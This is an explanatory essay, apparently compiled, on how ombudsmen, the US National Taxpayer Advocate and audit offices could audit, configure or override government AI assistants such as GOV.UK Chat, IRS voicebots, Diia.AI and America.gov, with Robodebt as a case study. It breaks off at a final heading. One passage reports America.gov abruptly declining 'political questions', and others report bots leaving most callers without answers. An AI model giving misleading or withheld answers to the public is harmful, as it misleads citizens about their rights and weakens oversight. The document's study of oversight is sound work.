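# Ombudsmen, taxpayer advocates and inspectors general as models of independent oversight for government AI assistants

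## Independent offices that speak for citizens, and the government AI assistants they might oversee

Many countries have public bodies that monitor other public bodies. Some take up complaints from people whom a tax office, benefits agency or prison has treated badly. Others inspect an agency's accounts and systems and report their findings to the legislature. Their titles and powers vary, but all are independent in the sense that they have some legal protection from the agency they monitor.

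Government agencies have begun to answer the public through AI assistants, which they set up and instruct themselves. A person who once phoned the tax office or read a leaflet can now type a question and get a reply written on the spot. Independent offices developed around letters, files and formal decisions, so it is unclear which of their powers cover these replies, or whether they could inspect an assistant, help write its instructions or correct its mistakes.

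### Four kinds of office

An ombudsman is an official, usually answering to parliament, who investigates complaints about public bodies. Sweden created the first one in 1809, when a new constitution let parliament elect a *justitieombudsman* to watch over judges and officials and prosecute those who broke the law. The idea hardly spread for more than a century, although Finland adopted it in 1919. Denmark's first ombudsman, the criminal lawyer Stephan Hurwitz, took office in 1955 and worked mainly through published criticism and recommendations. Danish ministers, unlike Swedish ones, answer to parliament for what their departments do, so other parliamentary states could copy the Danish model without restructuring their executive. Norway and New Zealand passed ombudsman laws in 1962, Britain in 1967, Australia in 1976 and the Netherlands in 1981, and more than 100 countries now have an ombudsman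 of some sort.

Parliament usually elects or approves the ombudsman, and complaints are free. The ombudsman can call for the file, question officials and decide whether there was maladministration, which means faulty conduct such as delay, wrong advice or unfair procedure, whether or not it broke any law. Many ombudsmen can also open an investigation without a complaint from an affected person, known as an own-motion investigation. The ombudsman then makes a recommendation, which the agency can normally refuse. Because wrong advice counts as maladministration, an ombudsman has grounds to investigate an AI assistant's answers even where the agency insists that the assistant merely provides information.

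An embedded advocate works inside an agency and has a legal duty to represent the people the agency deals with. The best-known is the US National Taxpayer Advocate, whom the Treasury secretary appoints to head the Taxpayer Advocate Service within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The advocate's staff take up individual taxpayers' cases, and the advocate can in some circumstances order the IRS to act. Each year the advocate also reports to Congress on the ten most serious problems taxpayers face. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* notes that by law neither the IRS commissioner nor the Treasury may review the text first. This independence does not extend to the service's resources. Its staff fell from 1,971 to 1,475 between January and December 2025, a loss of a quarter, while the IRS as a whole lost 27%.

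Inspectors general audit and investigate US agencies from within and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The president appoints those at the large departments with the Senate's consent, and the heads of many smaller agencies choose their own. Inspectors general have a right to the agency's records and usually produce a report with recommendations. They work to keep the agency sound rather than to help any one complainant. The IRS has its own, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which concluded in August 2025 that the agency's main telephone statistics did not reflect what callers experience.

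A public auditor examines government on behalf of the legislature. Most countries have one, under names such as national audit office or court of audit. In the United States it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president appoints its head, with the Senate's consent, from candidates that a congressional commission recommends. GAO works for Congress, often at the request of members, and two members of the House asked it to look at AI in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found 126 uses of AI in the agency's June 2025 inventory, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 24 concerned services to taxpayers. The inventory also left out some tools. The audit took almost two years, and the IRS accepted all eight recommendations. But of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO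 reports that dealt with AI at the IRS, the agency had carried out two by December 2025.

### What the assistants do, and how agencies set them up

A government AI assistant is a chatbot, voicebot or AI agent that a public body uses to answer members of the public or act for them. Assistants that run on large language models generally use a private company's model. The public body configures the model by setting its instructions, the documents it may draw on, the limits on its answers and the rules for referring people elsewhere.

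The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK Chat inside the GOV.UK phone app. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes the design at the pilot stage. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. A filter removes those likely to contain personal data and others that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000. The software rejects any question that contains something like an email address or a card number. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, then sorts the remaining questions by intent. If GOV.UK can answer the question, a search finds passages close to it in meaning, and the model writes a reply from them. Another model pass checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the reply only after this check, with links to the source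 pages.

Much of what matters to the user depends on choices made in designing these steps. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed every type of document on the site and weighted them so that some rank higher in the search results. They also wrote the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model rely only on GOV.UK guidance. They defined the set of responses from which the model selects, including one for people who ask for advice, and decided that the assistant should give a partial answer when the site has no complete one. None of these choices is sinister and most look sensible, but in each one the agency decides what members of the public will be told, and users cannot see these decisions from the chat window.

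GDS quietly released the assistant to app users on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. Before the announcement, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). They were a small share of the app's registered users, who numbered 563,000 in the week of the launch according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). Users have to opt in to the chat. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental. Since March 2026, according to its published roadmap, GDS has also been trying out AI agents that do more than answer questions.

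The voicebots at the IRS, the American tax agency, are far less sophisticated but handle far more traffic. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS routed about 27 million calls to them, by the National Taxpayer Advocate's count for its main account lines. (The same report elsewhere gives about 35 million voicebot calls for 2025 and does not explain the difference.) Callers hung up on about 11 million more calls before reaching a queue. Only 26% of all calls to the main account lines reached an employee, but the agency's headline measure for those lines was 60% because it counts only calls that the system routes towards an employee. The measure, which the IRS has traditionally used to judge its telephone service, therefore excludes calls handled entirely by a bot. In satisfaction surveys, about half of taxpayers found the bot for tracking refunds helpful, and 40% found the one for amended returns helpful.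 The agency has lost 22% of its customer service representatives, so the bots are likely to matter more.

Ukraine has gone further, with an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Diia.AI, the assistant in the state's Diia portal and phone app, runs on Google's Gemini model and remains in open beta. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), a user who asks for a residency certificate gets it within minutes, and the assistant notifies drivers of new traffic fines and supplies a payment link. A Channel 24 column in the Diia team's voice, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* ("From the digital to the agentic state"), describes a newer function. When a user asks for a credit history, the agent checks whether they are still entitled to a free report that year, fills in their verified tax number, sends the request to the credit bureau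 and returns a PDF in the chat.

Usage figures for Diia.AI call for some caution. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported just over 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates as of March 2026. By August, an official at the ministry's AI centre claimed in an interview that it had served more than 6.5 million people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ в "Дії" зможе сам платити штрафи* ("AI in Diia will be able to pay fines by itself"). The assistant's move into the phone app in May explains some of this thirtyfold rise in five months, and a broader definition of a user may explain some of the rest. For now, citizens still make each payment themselves, but the team plans to let them authorise the assistant to pay small fines, for example up to 200 hryvnias, as soon as they appear.

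### Whose side the assistant is on

An accountant or lawyer has a duty to the client, whereas a government assistant gives answers shaped by the agency, which may be the same body that can tax, fine or refuse the person asking. Much of the time this does no harm, because both sides want the same thing, such as a correctly completed tax form. Their interests differ when the person asks whether a refusal is worth contesting, how long there is to appeal, whether the agency itself made a mistake, or whether there is a discretionary relief that few people claim.

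An agency's assistant can be weak on these points even if the agency acts in good faith. GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, for the decent reason that bad advice can do more damage than none. But a claimant who asks whether to challenge a decision is asking for advice, and the government that made the decision also decides how the assistant treats such requests. The choice of sources has a similar effect. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) lists among the subtler biases of chatbots a tendency to present institutional assumptions as neutral facts. The paper is about officials, rather than citizens, who consult chatbots, but the worry seems at least as strong where the assistant may draw only on the institution's own pages.

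Counter staff, leaflets and telephone scripts always came from the agency too, which is why ombudsmen have long dealt with complaints about wrong advice. AI assistants differ in two ways. First, they are more uniform. A clerk can depart from the script when a caller is plainly in trouble, and another clerk may know the rule that the first one forgot. An assistant's configuration applies to every conversation, so a gap in it can cause a correlated error, in which many people suffer the same mistake. Second, human help is becoming harder to reach. On the 2025 figures, a caller who distrusts the IRS bot has rather poor odds of reaching a person.

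The newest of these assistants is an early example of how the government that runs a chatbot controls what it answers. On 29 September 2026 the US administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from official federal sources and runs on Gemini and, by one official's account, also on Grok. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reported plans to add transactions the following year, such as Medicare enrolment and passport applications, and an executive order that makes the site the single point of entry for the federal online services it covers. When first asked about the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show widespread fraud had changed the result, contradicting the president. Later in the launch it began to decline "political questions", and it gave the same response to users who asked whether the president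 had been impeached, according to Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot*.

TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* noted that the site had promised from the outset to stay out of politics, so the change may simply have brought the chatbot into line with its design. Still, the episode shows that a government can alter a national assistant's answers within hours, and that users find out only if they happen to ask the same question twice. Journalists will repeat a question about an election result, but probably nobody will repeat one about the time limit on a disability appeal.

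### Audit, configure, override

An independent office could try to protect the users of such an assistant in three ways, each requiring quite different powers.

Anyone with the app can test GOV.UK Chat by asking it questions and comparing the answers with the law, but a fuller audit requires access to its instructions, its list of sources and the record of real conversations. DSIT said that, for the pilot, the system kept questions and answers for 12 months and members of the GOV.UK AI team with the right permissions could access them. The team's test sets, which pair users' questions with ideal answers, were not public. The AI Security Institute, a government body outside the team, has tested the system for safety and resistance to manipulation. That work is useful, but it addresses a different concern from whether a claimant gets a full account of her appeal rights.

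Configuring an assistant means setting its instructions or vetoing the agency's. An office with this power could require the assistant to give any user who mentions a refused claim the appeal deadline and the ombudsman's address. It could also strike out a rule that treats questions about refused claims as requests for advice. America.gov suggests that a say at launch would not be enough, so the power would have to cover later changes too. One drawback for the office is that an ombudsman who helped write the instructions would later have to judge complaints about the answers they produced.

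Overriding an assistant means correcting what it tells people, suspending it, or reversing the consequences of what it did. Correction may be awkward in practice. GDS says it cannot make ad-hoc fixes for particular queries, because every change has to work across all of the site's guidance. If the fault lies in a source page, an ombudsman might do better to get the page rewritten, since GOV.UK feeds each updated page into the assistant's search index. Rewriting won't help if the model garbles a page that is already clear. Suspension is technically simple, but it takes the service away from everyone, including the people it was helping.

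An assistant's error can be reversed only if it produced something that can be undone, such as a decision, a document or a payment. According to the DSIT record's entry for appeals and review, the tool neither makes nor assists any decisions. On that view, a person who misses a deadline after a wrong answer can complain about bad information but has no decision by the assistant to appeal. Diia.AI's errors are closer to the kind that officials already know how to reverse. An official can withdraw and reissue a certificate with the wrong address, and if the assistant starts to pay small fines by itself, someone can order the state to return a mistaken payment.

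## The US National Taxpayer Advocate: orders for one taxpayer and directives for many

Most independent offices can only make recommendations. The US National Taxpayer Advocate can also give orders to the IRS, so it comes closer than most to having the power to override an AI assistant. The advocate can use a Taxpayer Assistance Order to tell the IRS to act, or stop acting, in one taxpayer's case, and a Taxpayer Advocate Directive to tell it to change a process that affects many people. Section 7811 of the Internal Revenue Code governs the orders. Section 7803(c) sets the timetable for directives and requires the advocate to report to Congress.

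### Orders for one taxpayer

Orders are for taxpayers facing significant hardship. *Taxpayer assistance orders*, the IRS regulation that implements section 7811, defines this as a serious privation that results from the way the IRS administers the tax laws. In one example, the IRS levies a bank account a week before its owner needs the money for surgery. Hardship also includes delays of more than 30 days, significant costs such as an accountant's fees, and any situation in which "a system or procedure fails to operate as intended". A voicebot that gives a caller wrong instructions would seem to qualify, provided that the caller suffers as a result.

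Under the IRS manual chapter *TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), hardship justifies an order only if the facts and the law also support relief, the advocate's staff lack the authority to fix the problem themselves, and the responsible IRS unit has refused or failed to act. The hardship must still exist on the day the order is issued. If an IRS employee has departed from the agency's published guidance, the advocate must weigh the case in the way most favourable to the taxpayer. The rule refers to employees, and it is unclear whether a bot that departs from the guidance would trigger it.

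An order can make the IRS release seized property, postpone a sale, speed up a case or reconsider it at a higher level, but it cannot settle what anyone owes. For example, if the IRS is about to refuse someone relief from a spouse's tax debt and the advocate's staff think the refusal is wrong, they can order the appeals office to delay its final decision and reconsider. They can attach their own analysis, but they cannot order the office to grant the relief.

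An order also cannot revive a right that has lapsed. The manual gives the example of a taxpayer who wants a hearing about a tax lien more than 60 days after the notice, although the law allows only 30. The advocate's staff will not press for that hearing, but they can help the taxpayer get a substitute hearing or ask the IRS to withdraw the lien notice. If the taxpayer was late because a bot had given the wrong deadline, an order could deal with some of the consequences but could not restore the original hearing.

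An IRS official who receives an order must comply or appeal in writing, and the advocate's staff may treat silence as an appeal. The dispute then passes up through the advocate's managers, each of whom raises it with a more senior IRS official. In the meantime, the IRS may do nothing that would prejudice the taxpayer on the disputed point. The IRS makes the final decision, but on its side only the commissioner or deputy commissioner can modify or rescind an order, and whoever does so must give the advocate written reasons. The advocate's staff generally cannot send an order to the Office of Chief Counsel, the agency's lawyers, and the criminal investigation division can block an order that might impede an investigation.

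Orders are rare compared with requests. In fiscal year 2024 the advocate's office took in about 257,000 cases and sent the IRS over 247,000 requests for action, but it issued only 1,051 orders, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Advocacy* (2024). The IRS complied with 718 of these as written and with three more after the office modified them. The office rescinded 33, and 297 were still pending. The IRS thus complied with 721 of the 754 resolved orders, or 96%. Part of that rate must be due to selection, because staff normally negotiate with the responsible official first and may order only what the law permits.

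The office issued between 96 and 4,062 orders a year from 2019 to 2024. The total varied partly because the IRS lacked the capacity to comply in most instances during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the office issued fewer orders then.

The IRS was also slow to act on a bulk order issued in October 2023 for more than 900 businesses waiting for a pandemic-era tax credit. The agency had stopped processing new claims that September amid a surge of questionable ones. The order required it to process over 2,000 claims by allowing each one, denying it or sending it for examination. The IRS and the advocate later agreed on a way to submit claims in batches. By late November 2024, the IRS had worked through about 10,500 of the 26,000 claims that businesses had brought to the advocate, although many of the rest had arrived later. Capacity would probably matter less with an AI assistant, since correcting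 one faulty answer takes far less labour than deciding thousands of claims.

### Directives for many

The bulk order applied a tool meant for single cases to 900 businesses. To correct a fault in the process itself, the advocate can issue a directive, which has a weaker legal basis. Congress wrote the Taxpayer Assistance Order into statute, but the power to issue directives comes from a 1998 delegation by Charles Rossotti, then IRS commissioner. The delegation lets the advocate "mandate administrative or procedural changes" that protect taxpayers' rights, prevent undue burden, ensure equitable treatment or provide an essential service. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 set deadlines for the IRS to respond to directives, but the power to issue them still depends on the delegation, which a later commissioner could presumably withdraw.

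Under the IRS's *Procedures for Taxpayer Advocate Directives* (2025), the advocate normally begins by sending a proposed directive to the head of the responsible unit, who has 90 days to reply unless the advocate sets a shorter deadline of at least 15 days. The advocate then has 60 days to accept the answer or announce a further step. If delay would significantly harm taxpayers, the advocate can issue a directive without proposing it first.

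The directive goes to the deputy commissioner. It specifies the actions the advocate wants and sets a deadline, between 45 and 90 days after issue, by which the deputy must comply, modify the directive or rescind it. If the deputy modifies or rescinds it, that decision is final unless the advocate appeals to the commissioner. The advocate has as long to appeal as the deputy had to respond, and this period can be extended up to a limit of 90 days. After an appeal, the commissioner has up to 90 days to enforce the directive or explain in writing why not.

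While a directive is in dispute, the IRS may continue normal operations, including the disputed practice, but must not take any step that would make later compliance impossible. A taxpayer with an assistance order therefore gets more protection during a dispute than the much larger group a directive is meant to help.

The December 2025 procedure sends every directive to the deputy commissioner, but the IRS eliminated that post during 2025, as the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* noted in June 2026. The statute lets the commissioner respond instead. But unless the agency gives the deputy's role to someone else, the advocate would have to appeal a rejected directive to the same person who rejected it.

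Advocates have used directives sparingly. In fiscal year 2020 the advocate proposed three and issued none, because the advocate and the IRS settled each concern first, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Uses Taxpayer Advocate Directives to Advocate for Change*. One of the three challenged a planned change to a standard IRS notice, a fairly close precedent for challenging an assistant's wording. The advocate neither proposed nor issued any directives in fiscal year 2023, according to the office's *TAS Advocacy* for that year.

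In Directive 2022-1, the advocate told the IRS to adopt scanning technology that could read paper tax returns and to deal with the backlog of unprocessed returns. The directive went through the whole appeal process. According to the IRS's *Taxpayer Advocate directives and related documents*, the agency's two deputy commissioners at the time modified part of the directive and rescinded part, the advocate appealed, and the commissioner answered the appeal in a memorandum.

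In January 2026 the National Taxpayer Advocate still listed outdated paper processes among the ten most serious problems facing taxpayers. By June the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require the IRS to scan paper returns instead of having staff type in the data. The IRS digitised over 750,000 more paper returns in the 2026 filing season than the year before, but it is hard to tell how much of that progress the directive caused.

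A directive may also have little force in a dispute about the law. The delegation covers relief for groups of taxpayers as well as administrative and procedural changes, such as the review of examination priorities that Directive 2012-3 called for. It does not mention interpreting the tax code.

The line between procedure and legal interpretation would be hard to draw for an AI assistant. Much of what a tax bot tells callers about deductions or deadlines depends on interpreting the tax code, so the agency could defend a disputed answer as a legal interpretation and refuse to change it. The advocate would have a stronger case for changing the procedural parts of the configuration, such as the rule for transferring a caller to an employee.

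### What the advocate tells Congress

The commissioner has the final decision on a directive, and after that the advocate's main recourse is publicity. The advocate sends reports directly to the tax committees of the House and Senate each January and June. The IRS, the Treasury and the White House budget office may not review them beforehand, except to check statistics in the January report. That report must name any order or directive that the IRS failed to honour in time, so a commissioner who rejects a directive cannot keep the rejection from Congress.

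The advocate also uses the reports to propose legislation, and some of these proposals change what the IRS has to tell people. In late 2025 Congress passed a law on the notices that the IRS sends when it corrects a mathematical error on a return. Following the advocate's recommendation, the law requires each notice to explain the specific correction and tell taxpayers that they have 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse it. Congress could similarly require an assistant that discusses what a taxpayer owes to mention the right to contest it. Legislation is a slow way to correct a script, but such a rule would remain in force if the agency's priorities changed.

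Erin Collins, the advocate, used her two 2026 reports to criticise the agency's bots. The January report listed the agency's failure to accurately measure the quality of its telephone service among the ten most serious problems. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Collins also told Congress in that report that complaints about unhelpful AI tools were widespread.

By June, Collins had figures showing that calls to voicebots had risen by 4% in the latest filing season, while employees had answered 20% fewer calls than the year before. The bots completed only 17% of their calls, and most callers transferred to an employee or disconnected. She argued that a modernised IRS should be "digital-first, but not digital-only".

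The completion rate is useful evidence that the bots leave most callers without a finished answer, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. A call would presumably count as completed even if the caller heard the wrong deadline and hung up satisfied. Someone has to compare the bots' answers with the law to find such errors.

The June report also shows how a message can mislead by leaving something out. The IRS sent about four million notices to people whose tax returns lacked valid bank details, telling them to go online to add the details or ask for an exemption. They could also ask for the exemption by telephone, but the notice did not clearly explain this or give the number. Taxpayers who struggled with the online account, such as elderly or disabled people, were the most likely to need the telephone option. An assistant with the same gap in its source documents could repeat the omission to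 everyone who asked, and an ordinary accuracy test might miss it because each sentence would be true.

### Twenty million calls in 270 days

Suppose a voicebot gives callers the wrong deadline for contesting a tax bill, and the advocate issues a directive to correct it. If the deputy commissioner takes 90 days to reject the directive, the advocate takes 90 days to appeal, and the commissioner takes 90 days to answer, the process lasts 270 days. At the 2025 volume of about 27 million calls a year, the agency's bots would handle about 20 million calls in that time (27 million × 270/365). If the advocate had started with a proposed directive and both sides had used the standard 90 and 60 days, the process would last 420 days, and the bots would handle about 31 million calls.

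This is close to a worst case. The advocate could skip the proposal and could appeal the day after a rejection, and the IRS might well correct an obvious mistake within days of hearing about it. Calls also increase around the filing season, so the number of calls would depend on when the dispute began. Most callers would not ask the question that the bot gets wrong. But if only one call in a thousand involved the faulty deadline, 20,000 callers would hear it during the dispute.

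The timetable makes more sense for a dispute like the one over scanners, where the agency has to buy equipment and reorganise work. It works badly for a bot, because the agency can change a script quickly, as America.gov's operators did, and an error reaches new people every day until the agency fixes it.

### An order fit for an assistant

The form for a Taxpayer Assistance Order requires the taxpayer's name, address and identification number, and the advocate must find that this person faces hardship. People who misunderstand their rights because of a bot may never realise it, and some will not have identified themselves to the bot at all. An order designed for an assistant would therefore have to let the advocate act on proof of the faulty answer itself, such as a recorded call or a test that anyone can repeat.

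The order would also have to cover the bot's configuration. Section 7811 lets the advocate order action "with respect to a taxpayer", which fits a levy on one person's wages better than a paragraph in a bot's source documents. A suitable power would let the advocate require changes to an answer, the page it draws on or the rule for transferring callers. It would need to bind any company that runs the bot as well. The regulation on assistance orders sets a precedent, since it already applies them to private debt collectors working for the IRS in the same way as to employees.

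The biggest change would be to protection during a dispute. An assistance order already prevents the IRS from prejudicing the taxpayer while an appeal is pending, and Congress could extend that protection to everyone who uses a bot. Once the order was issued, the bot would stop giving the disputed answer. It would transfer callers to an employee or, because employees are scarce, play a short message that both deadlines are in dispute and the earlier one is safer. The commissioner could lift the order with written reasons, but would have days rather than months to do so.

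The advocate may be wrong, and suspending a correct answer would also harm callers, especially when so few can reach a person. That harm would be limited if the order covered only that answer and left the rest of the service running.

Stopping the answer would still not help earlier callers. An order could require the IRS to search its call records, contact the people it had misled and extend any deadline it has authority to extend. The agency may have no authority to extend deadlines set by Congress. A bill that has passed the House would let Tax Court judges excuse a late petition for good cause. The advocate's example is a medical emergency, but a judge might also accept a wrong answer from the agency's own bot as good cause.

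### AI agents inside the advocate's office

The advocate's office would have to find these errors and draft the orders, and it is starting to use AI. It was one of the offices due to receive AI agents in a rollout the IRS began in November 2025. According to a notice in Collins's June 2026 report, staff developed parts of the report with AI assistance, then reviewed and approved the text.

In April 2024, before the recent staff cuts, more than half of the office's case advocates had less than two years' experience. Their case management system was over 20 years old, so they did tasks by hand that software could have done. An AI agent that sorts documents or drafts a chronology could give an inexperienced advocate more time to help the taxpayer.

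The office risks becoming dependent on the agency for the tools it uses to check the agency. If an AI agent that summarises complaints relies on the same guidance as the bot that misled the callers, it may repeat the bot's mistake, and a busy case advocate could miss it. The advocate would need to control how these agents are configured, including their source documents, and be able to test them without the agency's help. The ban on prior review keeps IRS officials from editing the advocate's reports, but it was not designed for IRS-supplied software that the advocate's staff use to write them.

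## The Australian Ombudsman, Robodebt and the automated benefit cancellations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates Australia's federal agencies from outside. Unlike the US taxpayer advocate, it cannot order an agency to do anything, so it has to persuade the agency to fix the problems it finds. It has twice investigated automated systems that wrongly took money from people on benefits. In 2017 it examined the Robodebt debt-collection scheme but did not discover that the scheme was unlawful. In 2025 it concluded that software had cancelled unemployment payments unlawfully.

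### From complaint to published report

Most of the office's work begins with one person's complaint. Staff can choose which complaints to pursue, and they resolve most of them informally. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026), the office finds subjects for wider investigations in its complaint data, its contact with outside groups and the press. It sometimes concentrates on a single case because many other people may have the same problem.

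The Ombudsman Act 1976 requires investigators to work in private. They question the agency and request its documents, and can compel it to hand them over, including legal advice it has received. The Ombudsman must also let an agency respond before publishing criticism of it, and so circulates a draft. Services Australia, which pays benefits, received the draft of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) on 30 June 2025 and had three weeks to reply. The Ombudsman published the final version on 6 August.

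Agencies can correct mistakes at this stage. The draft of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the cancellations, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), said that Services Australia had overturned 51% of decisions by private employment providers. The agency objected that its staff had instead assessed whether job seekers could meet their requirements, and the Ombudsman changed the wording. The agency also asked for a "more balanced view" of the system. The Ombudsman printed these comments at the back of the report, so readers can see what the agency wanted changed.

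Agencies accepted 91% of the Ombudsman's recommendations in 2024–25. If an agency does not act, the Ombudsman can report the matter to the prime minister and then to Parliament.

### How averaging created debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (later Services Australia) compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with the annual income employers reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned each fortnight.

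Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 for each of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

Her income appears to be A$1,000 a fortnight when it is averaged over all 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit should have been A$50 a fortnight, which is A$450 less than she received. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Her payslips would show this, but the department expected her to find them, sometimes years later.

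In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully raise a debt on averaged income alone. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### What the Ombudsman missed in 2017

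The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt early in 2017, after many complaints, and reported that April. The office examined how the department planned and introduced the scheme, how clearly it wrote to people and how easily they could enter their past earnings online. It found, for example, that the first letters left out the dedicated helpline's number. It also recognised that averaging could overstate a debt when someone did not enter their fortnightly earnings. Its eight recommendations were mostly about improving the service.

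But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. The woman's A$5,850 debt would be accurate in this sense, because the calculation is correct if the department knows only her annual income. The report did not resolve whether the law allowed the department to raise a debt on that information.

Officials had made that question harder to investigate. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that some had stalled and withheld documents the Ombudsman had asked for. According to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*, the documents included explicit advice doubting the legal basis of the entire scheme. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, said the commission had found behaviour "designed to mislead the Ombudsman".

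The commission blamed the departments, but it also found it disheartening that the institutional checks on the scheme, including the Ombudsman's office, had been ineffective. The government continued Robodebt for another two and a half years after the 2017 report, and could point to that report in its defence.

The office could have tested the scheme's legality without the missing advice, because the benefit rules were public. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, did so in 2017 and decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his reasoning reached few people.

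### What the Royal Commission proposed and Parliament enacted

The commission proposed that agency heads and their staff be legally required to assist the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain records. Parliament enacted both proposals, and the law took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The law also gives similar powers to the separate tax ombudsman.

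The government's bill provided for remote access to an agency's computer systems. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* explained that an agency might give an investigator a user account and password, or a laptop. Such access could be particularly useful for investigating an AI assistant, because the investigator could read its configuration and past conversations directly instead of relying on extracts the agency had selected.

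The commission also asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness. The Attorney-General's Department has since consulted on rules for automated decisions across government, but no law creating such a body appears to have followed by late 2026. *Robodebt must never happen again* (2025), by the independent MP Andrew Wilkie, described a bill he had introduced, which included changes to the oversight of automated decisions in social security. For now, the Ombudsman publishes a guide to automated decisions and plans further guidance where investigations reveal good or bad practice.

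### Software that followed the old law

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, job seekers can lose benefits if they miss appointments or don't complete other required tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs much of the software. Private employment providers set most of the tasks and record failures, and Services Australia decides financial penalties.

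A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia checks whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. A person found capable enters the "penalty zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must reapply and wait four weeks to be paid.

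Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The agencies did not change the software, so it cancelled payments as it had before 2022, as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. Officials did not consider the new question, and the software gave them no opportunity to.

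The Ombudsman traced this to DEWR's belief that the amendment only gave existing practice better legal support. When Services Australia saw the draft bill in April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it did not want to change the process, and the Ombudsman found no record of further questions. Within DEWR, the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

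Routine checks did not reveal the mistake. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had compared the system with the law. An AI assistant's test set could have the same weakness, since an assistant that gives the agency's ideal answer will pass even if that answer is legally wrong.

External lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raised the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally seek advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, without announcing it publicly. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them in September 2023 but thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk that they were unlawful.

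### The August 2025 findings

The Ombudsman formally concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. The 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. (The figure 9,642 sometimes appears, but it seems to be a misreading of the first report's overview, where the footnote number 2 follows 964.) After the July 2024 pause, another 45 people automatically lost payments under a separate provision when they should not have.

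These figures cover only part of the system. In the second report, the Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about other cancellations under that separate provision, citing a *Guardian* article that put the number of people affected at more than 300,000. The office did not verify this estimate, but it said the agencies should also apply its recommendations when correcting those cases.

The 2022 law had also required DEWR's secretary, its top official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework for people using employment services, covering matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR worked on a draft during 2022 and 2023 but deferred it after the Robodebt commission reported, because it wanted the framework to match the government's wider work on automated decisions. Three years after Parliament required these protections, job seekers still did not have them. The Ombudsman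 thought DEWR should have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary.

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, including that DEWR should not resume the cancellations until it had corrected the errors and put lawful procedures in place. Others covered staff training, continuing checks on the software and quicker action when errors were found. DEWR accepted all seven in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

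Much of the technical evidence came from a separate review that the consultancy Deloitte completed in June 2025. Deloitte concluded that the system had become increasingly unstable and said it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. The Ombudsman relied on documents, questions to the agencies and records of how officials handled cases. These methods were enough to show that the software did not follow a particular clause, but might not have uncovered a fault in the code.

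### Compensation and the December 2025 report

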